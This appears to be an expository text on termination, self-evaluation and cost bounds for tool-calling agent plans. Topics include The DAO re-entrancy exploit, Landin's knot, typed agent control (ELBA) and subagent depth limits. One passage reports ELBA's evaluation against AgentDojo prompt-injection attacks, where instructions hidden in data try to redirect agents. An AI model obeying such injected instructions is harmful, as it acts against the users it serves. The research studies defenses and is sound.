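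Computer scientists have argued about whether programs that keep data and receive new input can do more than Turing machines. *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction* (Wegner, 1996) claimed that they can. A Turing machine has its whole input on the tape before it starts, whereas an airline reservation system receives requests while it runs. Wegner argued that no finite tape can represent this input, because more requests can always arrive. The result of a bank balance check also depends on outside events, namely deposits and withdrawals that the operation can neither predict nor control.

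Wegner also imagined a program with no chess knowledge built in that can win half its games against two masters by playing both at once and copying each one's moves onto the other's board.

In *Persistence as a Form of Interaction*, Goldin and Wegner (1998) introduced the persistent Turing machine, which handles one input after another and keeps a work tape between them, like the plan that saved its progress. They called it more expressive than a Turing machine, using the computer scientist Robin Milner's sense of the word. *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (2004) proved that persistent machines are more expressive than "amnesic" ones, which start each input with no memory of the last. For example, a persistent machine can report how many requests it has received. A deterministic machine without memory can't, because it must give the same answer to the same request every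 time.

Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, objected that Wegner's definition of computability differs from the classical one. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, answered a later version of Wegner's claim with two constructions. First, they imagined recording on paper tape everything a user types into a computer. An identical computer that later reads the tape goes through the same states and produces the same outputs. Second, they made an ordinary Turing machine persistent by replacing every jump to its halting state with a jump back to its start state. The resulting machine never stops, but it is still a Turing machine.

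Cockshott and Michaelson are right on the classical question. If a program can compute a tool's new state and answer from its current state and a question, another program can compute the results of a series of calls from the starting state and the list of questions. Memory between calls therefore doesn't help a machine solve the halting problem. Wegner cited Turing's oracle machines as a precedent, but they can compute more than Turing machines only when the oracle answers questions that no program can answer, and a bank account doesn't do that.

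The recording argument is limited, however, because someone must make the recording while the first computer runs. The user's later input may depend on the computer's earlier output, so a log of one conversation does not show what the customer would have written in reply to a different message. Cockshott and Michaelson grant that outside input makes a practical difference. A computer needs such input, from a keyboard or network connection for example, to output more information than its startup program contains. For the same reason, a reviewer who has the full text of a plan and all its tools still cannot predict a run without knowing what other people will do to the data.

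### A tool that calls back too early

So far, each call has finished before the next one begins. This assumption fails if a tool starts a new run of the plan that called it. Programmers call this re-entrancy, and it can be dangerous when the first run has not yet updated its records. Consider a plan that pays out a customer's balance:

```
amount = call("get", customer)
r = call("pay", customer, amount)
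s = call("set", customer, "0")
return "paid"
```

Suppose that `pay` notifies the customer's software and waits for a response, and the software can request another payout before responding. If the balance is 10, the first run pays 10 and waits. The second run also finds a balance of 10, because the first has not yet set it to zero, and pays another 10. If the software requests a third payout before responding, the customer receives 30 in total. All three runs then set the balance to zero, and the records look correct. The payment repeats even though the plan has no loop and no run executes any line twice.

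An attacker used this weakness in June 2016 against The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. The fund was a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and can hold money. When a contract sends ether, Ethereum's currency, to another contract, it can run the recipient's code. When investors moved their share into a separate fund, The DAO paid them a reward before setting their balance to zero. The attacker's contract responded to the reward payment by requesting the same transfer again while its balance was still intact. This let the attacker move about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, out of the main fund. In July, most of the Ethereum community adopted a software change that returned the money to investors.

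Guaranteed termination did not prevent the theft. Ethereum charges for every step and stops a transaction that exceeds its budget, so all the attacker's transactions ended.

The usual remedy is to update the records before calling another program. If the payout plan sets the balance to zero before it calls `pay`, a second run has nothing to pay out. The plan then needs a branch for failed payments, or the customer loses the money. An Ethereum contract can cancel the whole transaction if a payment fails, but a plan that calls ordinary web services usually can't. It has to restore the balance itself, and after a timeout it may have no way to determine whether the payment went through.

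Another remedy is a lock that makes the plan refuse a second request for the same customer until the first has finished. The lock must return "busy" rather than wait, because otherwise the second run would wait for the first, which is waiting for `pay` to return, and neither would finish.

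## What happens when a tool can run plans?

An agent that repeats a task can save its plan and run it again later. Two tools are enough for this. `save` stores the text of a plan under a name, and `run_saved` looks up a name, runs the plan it finds there and returns the result. Both look harmless, but this plan never ends:

```
s = call("save", "p", "return call('run_saved', 'p')")
return call("run_saved", "p")
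```

The first line stores a one-line plan under the name p. The second line runs that plan, which then runs the plan named p, which is itself. Neither plan has a loop, and `run_saved` only looks up a text and passes it to the interpreter. The termination theorem doesn't help because it assumes every tool call returns. A call to `run_saved` returns only if the plan it runs finishes, so we would have to assume what we want to prove.

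With a condition, the same trick produces useful loops. Suppose the name "loop" refers to this plan, which uses `get`, `set`, `step` and `is_final` as before:

```
c = call("get", "state")
done = call("is_final", c)
if done == "yes":
    return c
else:
    d = call("step", c)
    s = call("set", "state", d)
    return call("run_saved", "loop")
```

If the store contains a Turing machine and its tape under "state", one call to `run_saved` with the name "loop" runs the machine until it halts. Loop-free plans with these tools can therefore compute every computable function, and they no longer need a scheduler to restart them.

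### Landin's knot

Programming-language researchers call this effect Landin's knot, after the computer scientist Peter Landin. Koronkevich and Bowman (2023), in *One Weird Trick to Untie Landin's Knot*, trace it to a paper of 1964 and demonstrate it in a small typed language of functions. Every program in that language terminates until they add cells, which hold a value that the program can replace. In a notation closer to that of plans, their example is:

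```
r = cell(identity)
def f(x):
    g = read(r)
    return g(x)
write(r, f)
f(0)
```

At first the cell holds the identity function, which returns its input, so f(0) would return 0. After the `write`, the cell holds f, so f(0) reads f from the cell and calls f(0), which does the same again. *An Introduction to Logical Relations* (2019) works through a similar program step by step.

Types do not prevent this, although they stop a System T program from applying a function to itself. The function f takes only a number as its argument and reads itself from the cell. The program type-checks because f maps numbers to numbers and the cell holds functions of that type.

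Koronkevich and Bowman argue that the problem is that a stored function can use the cell that holds it, not that functions can be stored at all. They propose giving every type a level. Numbers have level 0, a cell has a level one higher than its contents, and a function has the highest level among the outside variables it uses. Since f uses r, f's level is at least that of r, but r can hold only functions of a lower level, so the type checker rejects the `write`. They conjecture that programs in languages with this rule terminate, but have not proved it.

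A similar rule can guarantee that saved plans finish, and the proof is easy. The single store is replaced by several, numbered from 0, each with its own tools `save_n` and `run_n`. `save_n` rejects any plan that calls `run_m` with m equal to n or higher. A text search is enough for this check, since tool names in the small language are always constants. If the other tools are total and run no plans, the plans in store 0 always finish. If the plans in all stores below n always finish, so do the plans in store n, because every `run_m` they can call returns. Overwriting a plan doesn't break the guarantee, because its replacement has to pass the same check.

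A library of reusable plans could simply never overwrite a name, and let each plan run only plans that were already in the library when that plan was saved, with their names written out as constants. Each plan can then run only older ones, so the oldest can't run any.

### Why a terminating language cannot evaluate itself

Plans can run forever even without storage. Let `eval` be a tool that takes the text of a plan and an input, runs the plan on that input and returns the result. If a plan language includes `eval`, and `eval` works for every plan in the language, some plan in the language never terminates.

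The same proof shows that an interpreter for System T can't be written in System T. If every plan terminated, then the plan d(x) = eval(x, x) + 1, which calls `eval` once and `succ` once, would terminate too. But running d on its own text would give d(d) = d(d) + 1, which is impossible.

The small language can express such a plan even without arithmetic:

```
y = call("eval", x, x)
if y == "0":
    return "1"
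else:
    return "0"
```

Given its own text, this plan would return "1" if it returned "0", and "0" if it returned anything else. In practice it would never return, because each run begins by calling `eval`, which starts another run of the same plan on the same text.

Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, give the classical version of this argument, which shows that no total computable function can evaluate all total computable functions. They add that the same proof works for any smaller class of total functions that can express something like "+1".

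An ordinary program outside a terminating language can still run every plan in that language and always finish. As McBride points out, a total language's own evaluator is total, although one cannot prove this within the language. The contradiction arises only when a designer offers the evaluator to the plans as a tool, because the evaluator would then also have to run the new plans that call it.

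### Evaluators in levels

The remedy is to give plans an evaluator that rejects any plan that calls it. Let L₀ be a loop-free plan language whose tools are all total and run no plans. If a text is an L₀ plan, the tool `eval_0` runs it and returns the result. Otherwise, it returns "rejected". Because L₀ plans always finish, `eval_0` is total.

Let L₁ be L₀ with `eval_0` as an extra tool. This tool takes and returns plain strings and always returns a result, so the termination theorem also covers L₁. We can therefore build a total tool `eval_1` that runs L₁ plans, add it to L₁ to get L₂, and continue in the same way. If all plans at level n terminate, `eval_n` is total, so all plans at level n + 1 terminate. By induction, all plans terminate at every level.

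Each level can also compute something that the level below cannot. If `eval_n` replaces `eval` in the plan that swapped "0" and "1", the new plan belongs to level n + 1 and disagrees with every level-n plan p on the input p. A designer can offer all the evaluators in one language. Each plan names only finitely many of them, so it belongs to some level and terminates. The combined language still has no evaluator for all of its own plans.

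An interpreter can count the levels of nesting during the run instead of fixing them in the text. It allows n levels at the start and one fewer inside each call to `eval`. When none remain, `eval` returns "limit" without running anything. The same induction shows that every plan terminates. Bounded loops in Liu's formal language work this way, since each reference back to the loop carries a counter one lower than before.

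A depth limit is more convenient than levels because the same plan can run at any depth, but it can affect the result. For example, when the earlier plan that swaps "0" and "1" runs on its own text with no depth left, `eval` returns "limit", so the plan returns "0". With a remaining depth of one it returns "1", with two it returns "0", and so on, so raising the limit from ten to eleven changes the answer. The interpreter also has to keep the counter, because a plan that could choose its own limit could reset it at every call.

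A timeout on `eval` is harder to get right. The first run of this plan would stop waiting after T seconds and return "0", but by then it would have started a second run, which would have started a third. The chain continues in the background after the plan has returned unless the interpreter also stops every run that an abandoned call has started.

### The self-interpreter of Brown and Palsberg

In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) built a self-interpreter for System Fω, a typed language in which every program terminates. This seems to contradict the self-evaluation theorem, but they explain that type checking rules out the program that the theorem's usual proof depends on.

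In their setting, the type of a program's representation depends on the program's type, and the interpreter recovers the program from its representation. The diagonal program has to use x both as the representation of a program to run and as that program's input. Ding and Zhang explain that nothing guarantees the type checker will accept x in both roles, so the proof cannot construct its counterexample.

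How much such an interpreter achieves is debatable. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Andrej Bauer (2016) observed that Brown and Palsberg's definition allows a self-interpreter for practically any total language with numbers and pairs. He built one for System T, admitted that this abused the definition, and asked for a better definition. Commenters on the post pointed out that the traditional impossibility result assumes that programs are coded as numbers or similar untyped data, and that Bauer's own note confirms the result for that case.

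Plans are untyped data of this kind, since the tool receives each one as a string written by a language model. Ding and Zhang analyzed the corresponding setting for System Fω, with an interpreter that takes the code of any program, checks the types itself, and returns either the code of the result or an error value. They also assume a function that combines the code of a program with an input, much like joining two pieces of source text. Given this function, the diagonal argument works again, so no such interpreter can exist within the language. The small plan language does not need the extra function, because `eval` takes the plan and its input as separate arguments.

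Typed representations of plans may not avoid this problem. A model's output would have to be parsed and type-checked to become one, and plans that could call both the type checker and the typed interpreter could use them together to evaluate strings.

### Language-Based Agent Control

A tool that runs plans can also get the plan from a model. Coding agents already work this way. According to *Spine* (2026), Codex can start child sessions and collect their results, and Claude Code can call subagents from programmatic workflows.

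*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents a theory of such calls for typed languages, along with a Haskell library called ELBA. In Haskell, a program's type shows which side effects it can have. A developer calls the function `agent` with a prompt and a list of available functions, and the surrounding code determines the type of the result. ELBA prompts a model for a Haskell program of that type and checks the program before running it. If the check fails, ELBA sends the error message to the model and prompts it again.

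The types can express a policy. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The agent can obtain a value of type `Trusted Bib` only from the function that fetches an entry, and the function that writes to the file accepts only values of that type. The whole program must have type `BibIO ()`, which permits three library operations and any computation without side effects. A program that calls Haskell's ordinary `writeFile` has the wrong type, so ELBA rejects it. In a test on 100 topics, none of the agent's 925 citations had the wrong authors, year or identifier. An agent that searched the web and wrote the entries itself got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

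The generated program can call `agent` too. For example, it can fetch the first search result, add it to a new prompt, and let a subagent decide what to do next. This recursion replaces the usual agent loop. Inside a `BibIO` program, the subagent's program must also have type `BibIO ()`, so the same policy applies to it. A parent can give a subagent a stricter policy but never a looser one.

The formal model gives each agent call a depth n and treats the language model as an oracle, an arbitrary computable function that takes a depth, a list of definitions and a prompt and returns a program. A call at depth n + 1 gets a program whose own agent calls have depth at most n. If the program has the required type, it runs. Otherwise, the call returns `Nothing`. A call at depth 0 always returns `Nothing`.

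The trace of a run is the sequence of tool calls it makes that have observable side effects. A *type system property* is a condition on traces that holds for every program of a given type in the host language L, for example that the program touches only files in authorized directories. The soundness theorem states that every such property of L still holds after we add agent calls to L.

The proof replaces agent calls with ordinary L functions, one for each depth and result type. The function for depth 0 returns `Nothing`. The function for depth n + 1 works as follows:

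1. It asks the model for a program and checks the program's type.
2. It replaces each agent call in the program with the function for that call's depth, which is at most n, so the function already exists.
3. It runs the resulting program with `eval_t`, an L function that evaluates programs of type t.

These replacements leave the traces unchanged, by induction on n. The result is an ordinary L program with the same type as the original. Since the property holds for the new program, it holds for the original too.

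This model is deterministic, unlike real language models. Zhou and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't matter for the policies they study. That seems right for a policy that each run must satisfy on its own, because the proof holds for any program the model might write.

The evaluation of ELBA used the Slack tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. The Slack set has 21 user tasks and 5 attacks, which make 105 combinations. The baseline was CaMeL, a system in which the model writes the whole program before it reads any untrusted data. The table gives the range of completed tasks across four models. In the last column, the range also covers three forms of attack.

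| System | Tasks completed without attacks (of 21) | Tasks completed under attack (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| ELBA with policies | 8–10 | 40–52 |
| CaMeL with policies | 4–6 | 22–30 |
| ELBA without policies | 14–18 | 78–93 |
| CaMeL without policies | 13–17 | 55–84 |

ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because its agents call the model again after they read data.

Both systems resisted every attack even without policies, so this test could not show whether the policies improve security. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case, in which any subagent that read an injected instruction received it as its entire prompt. They made 735 attempts per model. Up to 42% of the injections succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them, because the policies are designed to forbid the actions that the attacks require. The policies also blocked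 legitimate actions, and the models completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks with them.

### Termination needs a separate proof

The soundness theorem does not show that agents finish. A program that loops forever without calling a tool leaves the same trace as one that stops at that point, so no condition on traces can tell the two apart.

The proof also cannot apply to a host language in which every program terminates, because it assumes that L contains `eval_t`. With `eval_t`, a program can evaluate a syntax tree as a function from trees to yes or no, apply that function to the same tree and return the opposite answer. The diagonal argument applies to this program as before.

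Haskell meets the assumption because it allows unrestricted recursion. But a Haskell program that only calls itself can have any type, so it would pass ELBA's check and then run forever.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that richer type systems could add further guarantees, including termination. The depth index makes it possible to prove termination, but the proof has to proceed one level at a time. It starts with a host language in which every program terminates, with no `eval_t` and no cells that allow recursion through Landin's knot. It also assumes that the model always replies, that type checking finishes and that ELBA limits the number of retries.

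Programs whose agent calls all have depth 0 terminate, because those calls return `Nothing` immediately. Suppose all programs with agent calls of depth at most n terminate. A call at depth n + 1 obtains and runs such a program, which finishes, so the call returns. Programs with calls of depth n + 1 therefore terminate. If a subagent returns a function instead of plain data, its parent may call that function later. The proof then has to show, as for System T, that the function gives a good result for every good argument.

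This argument does not require an evaluator inside the host language. The software that runs the subagents stays outside that language, and no subagent at depth n can start another at depth n.

### Recursive language models

A depth limit guarantees much less when the plans can contain loops. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes the system that Roy and colleagues used for comparison. In this system, a model repeatedly writes and runs code until it sets a final answer. It is meant for prompts that are too long for a model to read at once. The system stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and how it begins. The model sees shortened versions of the code's output.

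The code can also send pieces of the prompt to other models, except at depth 0. At depth 1 it can use `llm_query`, which makes a plain model call. At greater depths it can use `rlm_query`, which starts a new Python session where another model works in the same way. At the maximum depth, `rlm_query` falls back to `llm_query`, so the caller gets an ordinary answer instead of an error.

This limit keeps the nesting finite, but the rounds at each level can still go on forever, and so can a loop in the Python code. The induction by levels relies on every plan finishing if its calls return, which Python programs may not do. Zhang and colleagues note that one would typically limit the number of rounds at every level too. They leave runaway costs from sub-calls to future work.

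Deeper recursion helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On questions that require comparing pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 44% at depth 0 and 58%, 66% and 76% at depths 1, 2 and 3. On questions about code, it improved from 58% to 66% at depth 2 and fell back to 58% at depth 3. On a task of labeling and counting entries, Qwen3-Coder scored 48% at depth 1 and 26% at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which spread from one session to another. They also had to warn this model in its prompt to make fewer calls, because otherwise it made thousands for basic tasks.

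In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Daren Wang (2026) repeated part of the study with two other open models. When DeepSeek v3.2 had to find a phrase in a long text, it answered all 20 questions correctly without the system, but only 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2. The average time rose from 3.6 seconds without the system to 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 at depth 2. On the labeling task, the model's score rose from 0% without the system to 42% at depth 1, then fell to 34% at depth 2. The gain at depth 1 is weak evidence of better reasoning, since Wang found that the model's original answers were correct but in the wrong format.

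These were single runs with 20 questions each, on models that are now well behind the best. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trained models to delegate and reports gains at depths above one. The earlier failures may therefore have come more from those models' lack of such training than from recursion itself.

### Depth limits for subagents

Subagents can recurse without a saved plan if a model keeps passing on its task. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes this danger. An agent gives its whole task to a subagent with an identical prompt, the subagent does the same, and no agent ever does any work. ELBA's instructions forbid programs that only forward the whole problem to a subagent, but a model can ignore them.

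Many systems therefore enforce a limit. Both *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) and *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents based on small language models, allow three levels of nesting by default, which users can change. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, each subagent has the same tools as its parent, including the ability to start more subagents. *Recursive Agent Optimization* limits both the depth of nesting and the number of steps each agent can take. If every step finishes and starts only finitely many subagents, these two limits guarantee that the whole run ends, although the number of agents can still be very large.

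Ehrlich and Blackman use no depth limit in their coding agent, Volt. Before a subagent can start another, it must declare which part of the work it will hand over and which part it will keep. The software rejects the request if the subagent names nothing to keep. They argue that each level then has strictly less responsibility than the one above, so the chain must end.

This does not follow, because a quantity can shrink forever without reaching zero, as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on do. An agent could keep the job of checking the final result and delegate everything else to a subagent, which could do the same. Each would name some work that it keeps, but the chain would never end. The rule also exempts agents that split a task into parallel parts, and the agents working on those parts may split them again. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, which is evidence that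 the rule helps in practice but doesn't prove termination.

A proof needs a whole number that the software itself computes and that falls at every level. A depth counter is the simplest choice. In Roy and colleagues' system, the length of the text also works, because every split shortens it. A token budget would work too if each agent had to use at least one token before dividing the rest among its subagents.

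The counter must also cover calls that leave the agent and come back. The Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to tools, included a feature called sampling, which lets a tool server request text from the calling agent's model. A tool that seems to take and return plain data may therefore call a model before it returns. If that model can use tools, it may call the same server, which may request more text, and so on.

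A limit of three levels would not stop this cycle if each request from the server started a new session with a new counter. The agent's software has to recognize which call a request belongs to and continue the count from there. Alternatively, it can have the model answer such requests in text, without access to tools, so that the model cannot call the server again.

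## Can the cost of a plan be bounded before it runs?

A run that is certain to end can still cost too much. A reviewer can calculate the maximum cost of a loop-free plan in advance by knowing, for each tool, the most a call can cost for an input of a given length and the length of the longest answer. The cost may be measured in seconds, dollars or tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write and that providers charge for.

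### Adding up the calls

Let c(n) be the maximum cost of one call to a tool when its arguments total at most n characters, and let s(n) be the maximum length of the answer. The reviewer works through the plan from top to bottom and notes a maximum length for each variable. At a tool call, the reviewer adds up the maximum lengths of the arguments to get n, adds c(n) to the cost and notes s(n) as the maximum length of the answer. At a condition, the reviewer works through both branches and keeps the higher cost.

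The upper bound is at least the cost of the highest-cost path through the call tree. It holds for all of the tree's infinitely many branches because it depends only on the lengths of the tools' answers.

Take the billing plan from the beginning, with customer names of up to 100 characters and invoice numbers of up to 20. Suppose `find_invoice` costs 1 cent, `check_payment` costs 2 cents, and `send_reminder` costs 5 cents plus 1 cent for every 60 characters of input. A run that sends a reminder costs at most 1 + 2 + 5 + 2 = 10 cents, and any other run costs 3 cents, so the plan never costs more than 10 cents.

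Now suppose `find_invoice` returns the full text of the invoice, which may have 60,000 characters. The same plan can then cost about $10, although no tool has changed its prices. To bound the cost, the reviewer therefore needs both a list of prices and a limit on the length of every answer that the plan passes on.

Data can grow quickly even without a loop. If a tool returns two copies of its input, a chain of thirty calls turns 1 KB into about 1 TB. Each call takes little compute relative to the length of its input.

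Computer scientists usually call a program feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that it takes at most some polynomial number of steps in the input length n, such as 5n³. A fixed loop-free plan whose tools all run in polynomial time also runs in polynomial time. This is because a tool cannot write more characters than it takes steps, so each answer has polynomial length, and a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial.

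The degree may be enormous, though. Suppose a tool replaces each character of its input with a copy of the whole input, which turns n characters into n². Ten successive calls produce n^1024 characters, which for a two-character input is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

With a loop, even the polynomial guarantee fails. The earlier plan that doubled a list once for each of its n original items produced a list of n × 2^n items.

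### Second-order polynomials

Oracles raise the same problem in complexity theory. No fixed polynomial in the length of the input can bound the running time of a program with an oracle, because the oracle's answers may take arbitrarily long to read. Kapron and Steinberg (2018), in *Type-two polynomial-time and restricted lookahead*, trace the search for a better definition of feasibility to Robert Constable in 1973 and the first complete proposal to Kurt Mehlhorn in 1976. Mehlhorn described a class of feasible functions by rules for building them. Kapron and Cook (1996), in *A New Characterization of Type-2 Feasibility*, found an equivalent definition that bounds running time in terms of both the oracle and the input.

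For an oracle g, let |g|(n) be the length of its longest answer to any question of at most n characters, which we called s(n) above. A second-order polynomial is an expression built from whole numbers and n by adding, multiplying and applying |g|. *A Characterization of Basic Feasible Functionals Through Higher-Order Rewriting and Tuple Interpretations* (2024) gives an example that amounts to 3 × |g|(n) + n. Expressions can also apply |g| repeatedly, as in |g|(|g|(n)), which bounds the length of g(g(x)) when x has at most n characters.

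A program with an oracle is called feasible if a single second-order polynomial bounds its number of steps for every oracle and input. The Kapron-Cook theorem states that such programs compute exactly the functions in Mehlhorn's class, now called the basic feasible functionals.

Every loop-free plan meets this condition. A chain of 30 calls has a bound that nests |g| 30 deep. With the doubling tool, |g|(n) is 2n, so the bound is 2^30 × n. The plan that doubles a list once for each item fails the condition, because the nesting would have to deepen as the input grows, and any one expression has a fixed depth.

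Stephen Cook had proposed a simpler condition, requiring only that the number of steps be polynomial in the length of the longest string among the input and the answers. The doubling loop meets this condition because its longest answer is exponentially long by the end. Kapron and Steinberg therefore add a fixed limit on how often a program can send a question longer than all its earlier ones. The doubling loop sends such a question in every round, whereas a loop-free plan with k call lines can send at most k of them. Some feasible programs exceed any such limit, but Kapron and Steinberg prove that combinations of programs that stay within such a limit can solve every feasible problem.

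Their paper also gives a rule for combining bounds. Suppose a program with bound Q calls a tool that is itself a program with bound P. The tool's answers can't be longer than its running time, so we can replace |g| with P in Q. The result limits the outer program's steps, and so also the number of calls it makes and the length of each question. Multiplying that limit by the tool's maximum running time on questions up to that length bounds the total running time, up to a constant factor.

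Feasibility is an informal idea, so a proof can't settle whether these definitions capture it. Cook pointed out a function that met his own criteria for "intuitive feasibility" but lay outside Mehlhorn's class. Anil Seth later showed that this function can turn an elementary function (the kind that LOOP programs with two levels of nesting compute) into a non-elementary one. According to Kapron and Steinberg, attempts to tighten Cook's criteria led back to Mehlhorn's class, which is good evidence that the class is the right one.

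The definition is less useful for predicting how long a particular run could take. To work out |g|(n) by testing, a reviewer would have to try every question of up to n characters. If the questions are strings of zeros and ones and n is 20, there are over two million. Kapron and Cook proved that no feasible program can compute |g| from g. *Polynomial running times for polynomial-time oracle machines* (2017) notes a related difficulty, that second-order polynomials are not time-constructible. An interpreter therefore can't, in general, work out such a time limit quickly enough to enforce it.

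Both problems disappear if the tool's contract limits the length of its answers. If no answer has more than 10,000 characters, the reviewer can replace |g| with 10,000 and calculate a number. The interpreter can enforce the limit by rejecting longer answers, but the plan then needs a branch for rejections, as it does for timeouts.

A type checker can also guarantee feasibility for plans with loops. Hainry, Kapron and colleagues (2025), in *Complete and Tractable Machine-Independent Characterizations of Second-Order Polytime*, designed the first language with a polynomial-time check that accepts only feasible programs and accepts at least one program for every basic feasible functional. Every oracle call within a procedure must include a second string along with the question, and the language truncates or pads the question to be one character longer than that string. In their main example,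 the program computes this string before the loop starts, so the questions cannot grow from round to round. The checker rejects some feasible programs, because no program can decide feasibility in general.

### The cost theorem of λ_A

In an agent loop, a language model decides in each round what to do next, so a reviewer has no finished plan whose calls can be added up. The cost can still be bounded in λ_A, Liu's formal language for agents, where a theorem states that a loop limited to n rounds costs at most n times its most expensive call. With 20 rounds at 1 cent per call, the maximum would be 20 cents. Liu recommends this calculation for estimating costs before deployment.

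The theorem is false as stated. In λ_A, the body of a loop receives a function s that starts the next round, and the proof assumes that each round uses s at most once. The typing rule doesn't enforce this, because it only requires the body to take a function from some type to itself and return a function of the same type. The rule therefore allows the body s(s(x)), which uses s twice.

Let R(n) be the number of rounds for this body. A loop with limit n runs one round and then two loops with limit n − 1, so R(n) = 1 + 2R(n − 1). Since R(0) is 0, R(n) is 2^n − 1. For n = 20, that is 1,048,575 rounds. If each round also calls a tool for 1 cent, as in s(s(tool(x))), the total is $10,485.75 instead of 20 cents.

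Liu's list of results verified with the Coq proof assistant includes termination but not the cost bound. An affine type system, which lets a program use s at most once, would enforce the missing assumption.

The theorem also undercounts the calls within a round. Its proof counts one call per round, but a typical round has two, one to the model to choose a tool and one to the tool itself. Liu's comparison with actual agent runs allows two per round and gets a maximum of 40 cents for the same agent. The runs don't show which figure is right, because agents with limits of 20, 10 and 5 rounds made 15, 8 and 3 calls, which is below both bounds. The higher figure is the safe one, since an agent that uses all 20 rounds can make 40 calls.

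If each round of a loop starts at most one more round, the loop costs at most n × m × c, where n is the maximum number of rounds, m is the maximum number of calls per round, and c is the maximum cost of any call during the run. Finding c before the run is difficult because later calls usually cost more than earlier ones.

### Growing prompts

Many agents send the model their entire history in every round. Suppose the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each round adds 1,000 more. Twenty rounds then read

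2,000 + 3,000 + ... + 21,000 = 230,000 tokens.

Multiplying the first prompt's length by 20 gives only 40,000 tokens. Multiplying the last prompt's length by 20 gives 420,000, which is a valid bound, but a reviewer can calculate it only with a limit on how much text each round adds. If the first prompt is *a* tokens long and each round adds *d* tokens, the model processes *na* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 prompt tokens over *n* rounds, so the total grows with the square of the number of rounds.

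Providers often discount input that the model has already processed. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) estimates costs with this cached input priced at a tenth of the normal rate. In the example, 21,000 tokens are new and 209,000 are repeats, so the charge is the same as for 41,900 new tokens. The discount lowers the bill, but the bill still grows quadratically. With 200 rounds instead of 20, it is about 53 times as high.

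Compressing the history once it reaches a certain length limits the largest prompt. *Beyond Token Savings* points out that it does not limit the total cost, which also depends on the number of calls. Any calls made to summarize the history add to that cost.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the token use of eight models on 500 software-repair tasks. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. Each model attempted each task four times, and its most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task.

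The models were also poor at predicting their own token use. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and all eight models tended to guess too low. Two of them spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task. Newer models may do better, but even an accurate forecast doesn't cap what a run uses. *TokenCast* (2026) updates its forecast while the agent runs, because the text left by earlier calls affects the price of every later call.

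A plan can avoid most of this growth because each call receives only the arguments named in the plan. If 20 model calls each receive a 2,000-token instruction and one earlier answer of 1,000 tokens, they read a total of 60,000 tokens. The reviewer can also calculate this total from the plan's text and the limits on answer length.

### Nested agents and hidden costs

A depth limit keeps a chain of subagents finite, but the number of calls also depends on how many each agent makes. If each agent makes b calls, and each call starts another agent, for d levels, the total is b + b² + ... + b^d calls. With five calls per agent and four levels, that is 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 calls.

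| Levels | 2 calls per agent | 5 calls per agent | 20 calls per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 30 | 420 |
| 3 | 14 | 155 | 8,420 |
| 4 | 30 | 780 | 168,420 |

Three levels, the default in some agent frameworks, can result in 14 calls or more than 8,000. If each agent also resends its history, the number of tokens grows even faster.

This calculation requires a limit on what each subagent does, but the caller often doesn't know that limit. In the paper on agentic oracles, Wang divides a call's token cost into two parts. The orchestration token cost covers the query and the response, which the caller can see. The agentic token cost covers everything the tool does in between, such as model calls, searches, retries and discarded drafts.

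In an earlier paper, Wang assumed that the lengths of the query and the response bound the time and memory a call needs. This is reasonable for a single call to a fixed model but not for a coding agent, which may handle the query "fix the failing test" with one edit or with hours of trial and error and return "done" in both cases. No function c(n) of the input length bounds the time and memory such a tool needs unless the tool enforces its own limit. Wang calls such an agent an "opaque token-cost sink" and notes that even the bill may not show where the tokens went.

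Hidden work can still cost less overall. Wang proves that an agent that keeps its history internally can use far fewer tokens than a caller that must resend the history with every query. In the 20-round example, the agent would process 21,000 tokens if it could reuse old text for free, compared with 230,000 for the caller. If reused text is billed at a tenth of the normal rate, the agent's total is again the equivalent of 41,900 full-price tokens, and for long runs its advantage shrinks to a roughly constant factor. Delegating a task to an agent may therefore lower the caller's average bill but leave the caller no way to bound it.

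Another of Wang's results shows how average and maximum costs can differ. Suppose a tool tries several models in turn until one produces a usable answer, and the models succeed or fail independently. The average cost is lowest if the tool tries them in increasing order of cost divided by probability of success. For example, a model that costs 1 cent and succeeds half the time should come before one that costs 10 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. The average is then 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 cents, compared with 10.1 cents in the opposite order, while the maximum is 11 cents in both cases.

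### Estimating the cost in advance

Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, estimates the cost of some programs before it accepts them. These programs are rules that administrators write in the Common Expression Language (CEL), for example that a service must never have more copies than its stated maximum. CEL can go through a list but has no unbounded loops.

The Kubernetes documentation defines a cost unit that does not depend on the hardware. A simple comparison costs 1 unit. The cost of functions written outside CEL, which play the role of tools, depends on the lengths of their inputs. For instance, searching a text for a pattern costs roughly the length of the pattern times the length of the text, so searching a 10,000-character text for a 50-character pattern costs about 500,000 units.

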